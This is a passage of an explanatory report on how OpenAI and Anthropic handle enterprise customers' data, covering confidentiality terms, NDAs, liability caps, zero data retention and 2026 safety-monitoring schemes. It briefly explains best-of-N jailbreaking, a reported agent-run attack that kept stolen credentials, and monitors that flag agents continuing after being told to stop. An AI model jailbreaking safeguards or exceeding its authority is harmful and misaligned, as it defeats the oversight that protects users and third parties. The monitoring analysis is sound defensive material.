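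Some features fall outside these promises. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do not warrant that content in beta services will be secure, and they disclaim responsibility for data after it passes to another company's app. They also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents share on their behalf. Microsoft excluded Web IQ, a service that lets AI applications search the web, from its DPA in August 2026. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert warns that data used with Web IQ leaves the customer's geographic boundary. An administrator who switches on a new feature may therefore change the company's legal position without signing anything.

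### Consumer terms

An engineer who signs in with a personal account has a different contract. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, OpenAI's consumer terms let users keep their inputs and give them OpenAI's rights in the outputs, much as businesses get. But the terms also let OpenAI use all of that content to develop and improve its services, although users can switch off training in their settings. Any promises in the terms are made to the engineer. The employer isn't a party to the contract, so it can't demand an audit or a breach notice.

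API access falls under commercial terms even when an individual buys it, but a key that an engineer buys with a personal credit card probably doesn't protect the employer's code as well as the company's own account would. Anthropic allows people to accept its terms for an organisation only if they have the authority to bind it, and most engineers don't. The vendor would therefore probably owe its duty of confidence to the engineer rather than the company, which could make it harder for the company to show a court that it protected its secrets.

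### Other companies' secrets

The sensor maker has promised its supplier in an NDA to limit who sees the specifications. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, it also promises the AI vendor that it has all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs. If the NDA doesn't allow the disclosure, sending the specifications in even one request breaks both promises.

Someone therefore has to compare the NDA with the vendor's contract. Suppose the NDA permits disclosure to contractors who need the information and accept equivalent duties. Anthropic's need-to-know rule and duty of confidence would help meet those conditions. But the NDA may also let the supplier demand that every copy be destroyed, and Anthropic makes exceptions for automatic backups and for copies it must keep by law. If the NDA has no such exceptions, the sensor maker can't be sure of complying. It could ask the supplier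 for consent, or notify the supplier if the NDA requires only notice.

A product company may have dozens of NDAs, all worded differently, so approving one AI tool can mean writing to dozens of suppliers. The company may have to check its NDAs again when the AI vendor adds a subprocessor, and Anthropic's 15-day notice period leaves little time for that.

Software companies that build on AI models pass the same problem on to their customers. In February 2026 the data-security company Securiti (2026) announced on its status page that it had started using Anthropic for an AI agent feature, and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. That may have been true of their contracts with Securiti, but customers whose NDAs required notice of new recipients would still have had to give it. The German software company BRYTER handled this more formally, with an *Addendum Claude* (2026) that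 adds separate data protection terms for customers whose work goes to Claude models.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* mentions organisations whose "privacy or regulatory obligations" make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data, and describes a planned option to store monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. A company that has signed an NDA can face the same difficulty, even though an NDA is a private agreement.

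The supplier has no contract with the AI vendor. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives no rights to third parties. If the vendor mishandles the specifications, the supplier can enforce its NDA against the sensor maker, which can then try to enforce its own contract against the vendor.

### If the specifications escape

Suppose an intruder copies the supplier's specifications from the vendor's stored logs. The vendor's confidentiality clause covers the specifications because they were part of an input, even though the supplier owns them. But the theft alone doesn't put the vendor in breach, because OpenAI and Anthropic both promise reasonable protection, and theft can happen despite reasonable precautions.

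The sensor maker may find out late that its material was stolen. Microsoft would have to tell it promptly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do so only if the stolen material included personal data. Specifications often include an author's name and email address, which might be enough to require notice. Once the sensor maker knows, it would have to tell the supplier if the NDA requires it. Microsoft states that customers are solely responsible for notifying third parties.

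Even if the vendor was at fault, a liability cap limits what the customer can recover. Anthropic and OpenAI both generally cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. With invented but plausible figures, subscriptions for 200 engineers at $60 a month each would cost the sensor maker $144,000 a year. If it spent $50,000 on an investigation, paid the supplier $3 million and lost $2 million in profit when a carmaker canceled an order, it could recover at most $144,000, less than 3% of its loss. Three months into the contract, the maximum would be only $36,000.

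The two vendors also differ on which losses count. Anthropic excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI does too, unless it has broken its confidentiality or security promises. This makes no difference if the supplier's $3 million counts as a direct loss, since that alone far exceeds the cap. If the supplier didn't sue, the sensor maker could claim only for the investigation and the cancelled order, and could recover up to $50,000 from Anthropic and $144,000 from OpenAI.

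OpenAI also removes the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although the law may prevent a company from limiting its liability for deliberate harm.

The sensor maker's own liability may be larger. Both vendors promise to indemnify the customer, meaning they will cover the cost of certain intellectual property claims against it, but they exclude claims that arise from the customer's inputs. The customer also indemnifies the vendor, so if the supplier sued the vendor over the specifications, the sensor maker might have to pay for the vendor's defence and any damages. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement.

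A large customer can try to negotiate a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, but a small one may have to buy insurance or keep its most valuable files out of the tool.

### What certificates attest

Vendors often answer security questions with certificates. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, among others, and Anthropic offers its business customers a SOC 2 report.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as how it grants and removes access, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, which the auditor checks by testing samples. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add confidentiality,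 privacy or other subjects.

An ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside body has confirmed that the company has a management system for identifying security risks, deciding how to treat them and checking the results. The certificate covers only the parts of the company named in its scope.

Both give a customer good reason to believe that a vendor takes security seriously, which few customers could establish alone, but they don't show that no one has broken in or that no employee has misused the customer's prompts. An auditor may not have looked at a feature released last month, and OpenAI states that its beta services haven't had the same auditing as its other services. A customer should therefore read the report, especially the products and dates it covers and any failures the auditor found. The report also normally lists controls the customer has to run, such as removing the accounts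 of staff who leave.

### Enforcing a promise that is hard to check

The vendors have a good case that their promises are worth something, because the promises are binding contracts. A vendor that trained on an enterprise customer's code after promising not to would risk lawsuits and its reputation with every other business customer. Customers are also not limited to capped damages. OpenAI accepts that money alone would not make up for a wrongful disclosure and that the customer may seek a court order to stop it. Anthropic sends most disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to the courts, but lets both sides seek such orders.

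But the customer has to know about a breach before it can enforce the contract. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a competitor that benefits from a stolen design has no reason to reveal it. The vendor can send a breach notice only if it detects the breach. Because arbitration is usually private, one customer may never hear that another had the same complaint.

A yearly audit, with its time and scope agreed in advance, is better suited to finding weak procedures than to catching a single employee who read something they shouldn't have. The vendor's access logs would be better evidence of that. Anthropic logs what its employees do in systems that hold customer data, and OpenAI promises in its security annex to keep an audit trail of requests for access to stored production data. Neither company's standard terms entitle customers to see these logs on request, though OpenAI requires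 its own suppliers to hand over their audit logs when it asks.

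## What zero data retention covers

A customer that can't check how a vendor treats stored content may prefer a vendor that doesn't store it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor doesn't store the customer's content, but ZDR is available only to approved customers and for some features.

Retention means that the vendor keeps a copy of customer content after answering the request. Training use means that the vendor uses the content to change a model's weights. Human review means that a person at the vendor or one of its contractors reads the content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises zero data retention customers that it doesn't keep their prompts or responses, that its personnel can't review them, and that it doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in.

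A vendor can retain content without training on it, as OpenAI does by default on its API. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that it does so to detect misuse, not to train on them. A vendor could also train on a customer's firmware and delete the file the next day, leaving no stored file for the customer to ask it to delete. Human review depends more on retention because a reviewer needs a copy to read, but the copy can be short-lived.

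The promise about review applies only to human review. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's automated safety systems still process content from customers with zero data retention.

### What OpenAI stores by default

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

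Application state depends on the endpoint, which is the address a program uses for one kind of request. The Chat Completions endpoint normally stores no text. OpenAI's overview table also lists "None" for Responses, another endpoint that agents can use. However, a note further down says that Responses stores each response for at least 30 days by default. A developer can turn this off with the "store" setting, but one who reads only the table could easily miss the default. The company would then have two copies at OpenAI, one in each kind of storage.

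Other endpoints store content until someone deletes it. These include the endpoints for uploaded files, saved conversations, agents and batches (large sets of requests that OpenAI processes together). For saved conversations, even the abuse-monitoring copy stays until deletion. OpenAI doesn't remove material from its Assistants endpoints until 30 days after the customer deletes it.

### OpenAI's six settings

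An API customer needs OpenAI's approval to use any arrangement other than the default. The table shows what happens under each arrangement to text sent to an endpoint that qualifies for ZDR.

| Setting | What remains after the answer | Where | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, plus any application state | OpenAI | Staff and contractors with an authorised reason |
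| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Application state only | OpenAI | The same people |
| ZDR | No text, apart from brief technical copies | OpenAI, for the technical copies | No one at OpenAI |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted records of some requests, for 30 days | The customer's own cloud storage | OpenAI's software, but not its staff |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | OpenAI's software, and people only if the law requires it |
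| Safety Retention | Content that OpenAI's classifiers flag | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Modified Abuse Monitoring suits a company that wants to use saved conversations and files but doesn't want its prompts in the logs. ZDR removes the same content from the logs and also forces the "store" setting off for Responses and Chat Completions, even if a program sets it to on. Neither setting stops the other endpoints from storing content.

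Private Safety Processing lets OpenAI's software look for misuse across related requests, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. According to Convective, OpenAI began introducing it on 22 September 2026. The software saves a record when a classifier flags a request or when the request is sampled. It keeps the record for 30 days, and the customer may not delete it sooner.

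OpenAI, not the customer, decides when the last two settings in the table apply. It may withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It may impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A company with ZDR could therefore lose it for one model and keep it for the others, so the written notice should go to someone who knows which projects contain secrets.

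The company's own administrators can also switch ZDR off. They choose a setting for the whole organisation but can give any project a different one, including "None". To find out what applies to the sensor firmware, someone has to check the project that the coding agent uses.

### Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms

Anthropic now calls its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement "Legacy ZDR". Under this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in storage, as opposed to being processed) after it returns the answer. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, so a company that sets up a second organisation for a new division has to request the arrangement again.

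Legacy ZDR covers Anthropic's main text endpoint, and Claude Code when it runs on a commercial API key. Claude Code on an Enterprise plan has a separate ZDR offer. ZDR doesn't cover the chat interface on Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their accounts and try out prompts. If an engineer tests a prompt in the Console with real firmware, ZDR doesn't cover that data, even though it still covers the company's own programs. OpenAI also limits ZDR to API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans.

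Anthropic's most capable models normally fall outside Legacy ZDR too, because of the 30-day rule.

The two vendors differ most over content that looks like misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years despite the ZDR agreement. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, whether or not it keeps the text. OpenAI promises that its personnel can't review a ZDR customer's text, and it must give written notice before moving the customer to Safety Retention. Anthropic's documentation sets no such condition for flagged sessions. The difference would rarely affect a sensor company, but a company whose engineers test locks or look for security flaws might have sessions flagged quite often.

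Without ZDR, Anthropic keeps some copies for much longer than 30 days. Employers can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their staff's machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the employer sets a different period. The Compliance API doesn't capture local sessions under ZDR.

### What ZDR leaves out

Some features can't work without storage. A company that submits 10,000 requests overnight expects to collect the answers in the morning, so the vendor has to keep them somewhere. Both vendors exclude such features from ZDR, and both list further exceptions:

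- **Files and saved work.** ZDR doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps files, conversations, agents and batches, although a developer can give a file an expiry date. Anthropic keeps files until deletion or expiry, batches for 29 days, and data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days.
- **Cached data.** When many requests begin with the same long text, a vendor can save the numbers the model computed from it and avoid repeating the work. OpenAI may store these numbers in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model, for up to 24 hours. They aren't readable text, but the model can use them in place of the text, so they contain much of the same information. Anthropic holds its version in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.
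- **Slow and spoken answers.** A program can ask OpenAI to work on a request in the background and check later for the result. OpenAI then stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. It stores audio answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue.
- **Images of possible child abuse.** OpenAI scans images and files for such material. It keeps any image that its classifier flags, under every setting, so that a person can review it. US law requires the company to report apparent cases.
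- **Outside tools.** Whatever an agent sends to another company's service falls under that company's retention policy.
- **Metadata.** OpenAI's ZDR promise concerns customer content, so it doesn't cover usage statistics, billing information or the templates that developers write for structured answers. Anthropic stores such templates for up to 24 hours after their last use. It tells healthcare customers not to put patient information in them.

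A developer may not notice when a request uses a feature outside ZDR, because the API usually accepts the request and Anthropic stores the data under that feature's own policy. By contrast, in Anthropic's separate arrangement for customers that handle health records covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. Versions of Anthropic's web search tool released since February 2026 run code to filter their results, which takes them outside ZDR by default. A developer can turn the filtering off, but won't get an error message if they update the tool without doing so.

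A customer can protect content that OpenAI has to store with a customer-managed key, which is an encryption key that the customer controls. No one can read the stored data without the customer's permission. OpenAI applies the key to application state, but a few features, including the Assistants endpoints, don't support it and return an error. The customer can use the key to cut off access to a file it forgot to delete, though the key doesn't shorten retention.

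### The sensor maker's request under each setting

Suppose the sensor maker's coding agent uses OpenAI's Responses endpoint and sends the faulty firmware as plain text, along with a few voltage limits copied from the supplier's specifications.

By default, OpenAI keeps one copy of customer content in its abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days and another in application state for at least 30 days. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the log copy, but the application state copy remains unless the developer has turned storage off. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes both copies, though OpenAI still keeps the metadata and may keep an encrypted cache until the next day.

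With Private Safety Processing added, the sensor maker's own cloud storage may hold an encrypted record. OpenAI's staff can't read it, but the sensor maker would have another copy of its supplier's figures. If the supplier's NDA requires immediate destruction, the 30-day minimum retention period could be a problem. Private Retention would put the encrypted copy at OpenAI instead. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI would keep the text only if a classifier flagged it, but a person could then read it.

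If the agent had sent the same text to Anthropic under Legacy ZDR with a qualifying model, Anthropic would have stored neither the prompt nor the answer unless its systems flagged the session.

Suppose the engineer uploads the supplier's complete specifications to OpenAI's Files endpoint, and the agent posts a question about the chip to an outside issue tracker. Under ZDR, OpenAI still doesn't store the prompt or the answer. But the specifications stay at OpenAI until someone deletes them or they expire, just as they would without ZDR, and the issue tracker's operator keeps the question for as long as its own policy allows. This request therefore leaves more of the supplier's material outside the company than the plain-text version did under the default setting, where the log would have expired.

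The engineer could avoid the stored file by attaching the specifications to the request, which both vendors allow under ZDR. The issue tracker has no equivalent fix. If the tracker is linked through Anthropic's connector for outside MCP servers, Anthropic also keeps the connector's data under its standard policy, because the connector doesn't qualify for ZDR.

### When a court overrides deletion

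Vendors promise to delete data except where the law requires them to keep it, and in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep data. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang initially refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked why the company couldn't separate out or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete.

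The publishers in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* had argued that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang (2025) had received no assurance from OpenAI that it would preserve those chats, and on 13 May ordered the company to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

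On 16 May, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. OpenAI objected to the district judge, arguing that nothing in the record justified such a broad order and that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Gülen (2025).

Whether the order affected a customer depended on which product they used. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as affected, along with the API for customers without ZDR. ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version of ChatGPT and ZDR endpoints were exempt.

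The exemptions had different causes. OpenAI had no stored ZDR prompts to preserve, and an order about data that it "would otherwise" delete didn't require it to start recording them. It does store Enterprise conversations, which were exempt because Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them. A judge in another case might not exclude them. ZDR therefore protects better against this kind of order, although it doesn't protect uploaded files, which the vendor stores.

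OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and said the order didn't change its training policies. It was keeping content it had promised to delete, but this did not lead to the content being used for training or routinely reviewed by people.

The publishers and OpenAI later negotiated an end to the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September 2025, except for the output logs of accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites. OpenAI must also keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October 2025 OpenAI described the remaining material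 as limited user data from April to September. That data starts before the May order, presumably because OpenAI still had about 30 days of older logs when the order arrived.

Team was a business product that a small engineering company could easily have used. Suppose the sensor maker had pasted the supplier's specifications into a Team conversation in June 2025, deleted the conversation, and assured the supplier a month later that no copies remained. That would have been false, because OpenAI still had the text under the court's order.

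## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for safety monitoring

In June 2026, Anthropic told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that they would have to give it up to use its strongest models. Anthropic wanted to keep their prompts for 30 days to check them for misuse. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced systems that check for misuse in data held in the customer's own cloud storage.

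### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on every platform that offers the models it covers. The rule took effect on 9 June and first applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to any customer, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic calls the models under this rule "covered models" and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

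Consumers and most businesses saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. Customers with ZDR could still use it with older models, but only in separate workspaces (divisions of an account with their own settings), because Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR in a workspace that can access a covered model. The sensor maker could have used an older model in a ZDR workspace for its firmware and Fable in another workspace for less sensitive work. On Microsoft Foundry, it would have needed a second Azure subscription to do this.

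In June, Anthropic's staff could read retained conversations only if its systems had flagged them for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read them using tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. By October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a reason for review and no longer mentioned the block on copying. It also let Anthropic keep data for more than 30 days if its automated systems had flagged it, where the June version had required a safety investigation. Anthropic's list of covered models still has the narrower exception. The company may not have changed what it does, but the October page gives customers weaker commitments to rely on.

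### From objections to new systems

Customers told Anthropic that retention was a practical problem because when they add another company that holds sensitive data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. The sensor maker would have the same trouble with its suppliers' NDAs. Some customers also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That claim is too sweeping, because the GDPR covers only personal data and limits storage without forbidding it.

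On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content. It didn't name Anthropic, but Axios compared the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

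Anthropic responded the next day, according to *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It still wanted 30 days of data, but would let customers keep it in their own cloud accounts. On 1 September it announced this arrangement as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, so the work probably began before OpenAI's preview, though 新智元 suspects the preview forced the announcement.

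On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explained that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they control where. This is more accurate than CX Today's headline, which is misleading because the storage requirement remains. OpenAI began introducing PSP three weeks later.

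In late November 2026 a company that wanted a frontier model had these options:

- **Anthropic's default.** Anthropic, or in some cases the cloud provider, keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Any commercial customer can use Fable on these terms.
- **EFS.** Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a public beta for eligible organisations that use Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Anthropic checks each applicant's eligibility, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access.
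- **Temporary ZDR.** Eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications until they move to EFS. Anthropic can withdraw this at any time. A coding agent that repairs the sensor maker's firmware would count as internal, but a support chatbot for buyers of the sensors probably wouldn't.
- **PSP.** OpenAI is adding API customers in phases. They need approval for ZDR and have to set up the storage themselves.

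### The argument for keeping prompts

Anthropic's case for the June rule runs as follows.

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across many requests.
2. To find it, monitoring software needs stored content that it can analyse together.
3. The vendor has to hold that content.
4. Therefore a customer of the most capable models can't have ZDR.

OpenAI agrees that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and the evidence for this is good. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Software that examines each request alone would miss the repetition. Pogorelec cites a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which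 an AI agent delegated parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

It is less clear how much content the software has to store, and for how long. A counter that detects near-identical prompts within an hour could catch a best-of-N attack without keeping anything for a month. A slow espionage campaign is a better reason for long storage, though scores and summaries might be enough even then. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something, but that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. Scores are less useful to the person investigating an alert. A score for "network intrusion" could come from a thief or from a tester the company hired,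 and the text would often show which.

The weakest claim is that the vendor has to hold the content, and PSP and EFS both reject it. Software can analyse a file in someone else's storage if it has permission to read it. Even under the June rule, data from Amazon Bedrock stayed in AWS and data from Google's service stayed with Google, so the rule didn't depend on Anthropic's own storage. Keeping the data in the customer's account would have been a smaller change than the dispute suggested.

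### How Private Safety Processing works

The steps below combine OpenAI's announcement with the consultancy Convective's account of its implementation guide.

1. OpenAI's classifiers check each request as it arrives, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
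3. Automated systems read related records together and look for patterns of misuse. They also look for agents that exceed their authority, for example by carrying on after a user has told them to stop.
4. When they find a pattern, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
5. The customer investigates with its own records. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to take enforcement action, and the customer can appeal.

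Convective explains that if the customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. OpenAI's software still has to read the records, so the customer has to let it use the customer's key. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, which covers customer-managed keys in general, the customer keeps the master key and gives OpenAI permission to send encryption and decryption requests to the customer's key service. If PSP works the same way, a customer could lock OpenAI's software out by withdrawing that permission, but that would also stop the monitoring.

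With Private Retention, OpenAI holds the encrypted records itself. In August it promised that its staff would have no copy of the keys and so couldn't read the content. But its current documentation allows human review if the law requires it. That exception would have little effect if OpenAI couldn't decrypt the content, so customers have reason to ask what OpenAI could do under a legal order.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

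EFS uses the same division of labour but appears to store more.

1. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check each request.
2. The prompts and outputs go to storage that the customer controls. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may read it and logs each access.
4. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, in which new data replaces old. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.
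5. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through an API.
6. The customer's own staff review it.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, read and move the data.

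Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate settings. A company that wants to keep Anthropic's reviewers away from its firmware should therefore check that it has turned on automated review as well as storage. Reports differ on how long customers must keep the data. In August, 新智元 reported a 30-day requirement, while The Stack reported that customers could apply their own retention policies.

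| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Prompts and outputs | Referred and sampled exchanges | Prompts and outputs |
| Where | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Keys | Customer-managed keys optional | Customer-managed keys optional | Customer's keys |
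| What the software reads | Retained traffic | Stored records | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the vendor's staff see after a flag | The flagged content | Category and severity | No prompts or responses |
| Who reviews the flag | The vendor's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |

PSP's selective storage leaves fewer copies of the supplier's specifications, but it could miss more attacks. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 100 requests, a classifier flags none of them, and PSP samples 2% of traffic (a hypothetical rate). EFS would store all 100 requests. PSP would store two on average, which may be too few to show a pattern, and there is a 13% chance it would store none.

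### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Both systems give the customer control of the stored data, but the vendor's software still decrypts it for analysis. The customer has to trust that the software does nothing else with the data and that no administrator reads it from the machine's memory.

In confidential computing, a processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of encrypted memory that neither the operating system nor the people who run the machine can read. Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running in the TEE. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip. The customer releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of a version it has approved. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which a model's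 weights are also locked until such a check succeeds, and adds that large models need this protection on their graphics processors as well.

Meta already runs such a system for WhatsApp. The company's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes AI features that use confidential computing hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, with remote attestation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements don't mention either technique, so a customer shouldn't assume that PSP or EFS uses them. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on PSP, which a customer's security team can check for details of attestation. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in a conference talk (*Improving Safety with Privacy*) that such techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for running models inside TEEs, which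 is a different task from searching stored prompts for misuse.

In attestation, a matching fingerprint proves which program is running, but the customer still has to know what that program does, and every update changes the fingerprint. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system itself.

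### Theft, misuse, false alarms and court orders

Suppose a thief gets the sensor maker's API key and uses it to plan break-ins at other companies. The sensor maker is a victim and wants to know quickly. EFS looks for signs of stolen credentials and directly alerts the sensor maker's security team, which can cancel the key within minutes. But the stored prompts are a new target. If the thief also has access to the sensor maker's cloud account, they might read weeks of firmware and supplier data there, or delete the evidence.

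Storing prompts with the vendor has an advantage if a thief holds keys from 20 companies and splits the work evenly among them, because a vendor that holds all the traffic can compare the accounts. Anthropic promises detection across "sessions and accounts" in its announcement but doesn't explain whether the software links one customer's data with another's. Linking activity on Amazon Bedrock with activity on Google Cloud would be even harder, because each provider runs its own monitoring.

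Under both systems, a company that plans attacks would receive the alert about its own conduct and could ignore it. OpenAI would still learn the alert's category and severity, and could use them to restrict the account. It could also move the customer to Safety Retention, the setting that lets its reviewers read flagged content, but it has to give written notice first, which would warn the customer. Anthropic's announcement describes sending flags to the customer, but doesn't cover what Anthropic itself learns or what happens if the customer does nothing. Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block individual requests, and its eligibility checks should keep out some bad customers, though a front company with a respectable record might pass them.

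The monitoring may flag normal work as an attack, such as when an engineer at the sensor maker asks an agent to get past the lock on a chip's debugging port to repair firmware. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could read the session and clear it. This would take none of the sensor maker's time, but an outsider would have read its firmware. Under EFS, one of the sensor maker's own staff would look up the stored session and close the case. With PSP, the company might also have to persuade OpenAI, which would have seen only the alarming category assigned to the session, that the work was harmless. It could send OpenAI the session, but if the agent had opened the supplier's specifications, showing them to a human reviewer could break the NDA. The sensor maker would then have to remove the specifications first or appeal without the session.

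A court can order a vendor to preserve and hand over the data it holds, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with The New York Times. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in that case. Under PSP with ZDR, or under EFS, the vendor has no stored prompts to hand over. But OpenAI would still have its index and the alert categories, and either vendor would have metadata.

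The sensor maker would be more exposed in a lawsuit, because it would hold records that ordinary ZDR wouldn't have created. If its supplier sued it, the supplier could demand those records as evidence, and the sensor maker would have to suspend their automatic deletion. A court might also order a vendor to use its software's access to read a customer's storage. If the vendor had to change the program to comply, attestation would make the change harder to hide, because the program's fingerprint would also change.

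### How many alerts a customer would have to review

The vendor employed the reviewers under the June rule, but customers staff the alert queue themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security teams at regulated firms that the queue is "yours to staff".

The size of the queue depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. In an example with invented figures, a company has 4,000 engineers who each run ten sessions a day, 20 days a month, for a total of 800,000 sessions a month. Four of those sessions involve real misuse, the monitoring catches three of them, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes per alert.

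| False alarms | Alerts per month | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 83 | 3.6% | 28 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 803 | 0.4% | 268 hours |

Reviewing alerts at the lower rate would take less than a fifth of one person's time. At the higher rate, it would take nearly two full-time reviewers, who would dismiss about 267 alerts for each real one and might start closing them unread. The sensor maker's 200 engineers would produce a twentieth as many alerts, perhaps four a month at the lower rate. With so few alerts, the company's reviewer would get little practice at telling a clumsy debugging session from an intrusion. A vendor's reviewers would get more, because they see cases from many companies.

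### Effects on safety

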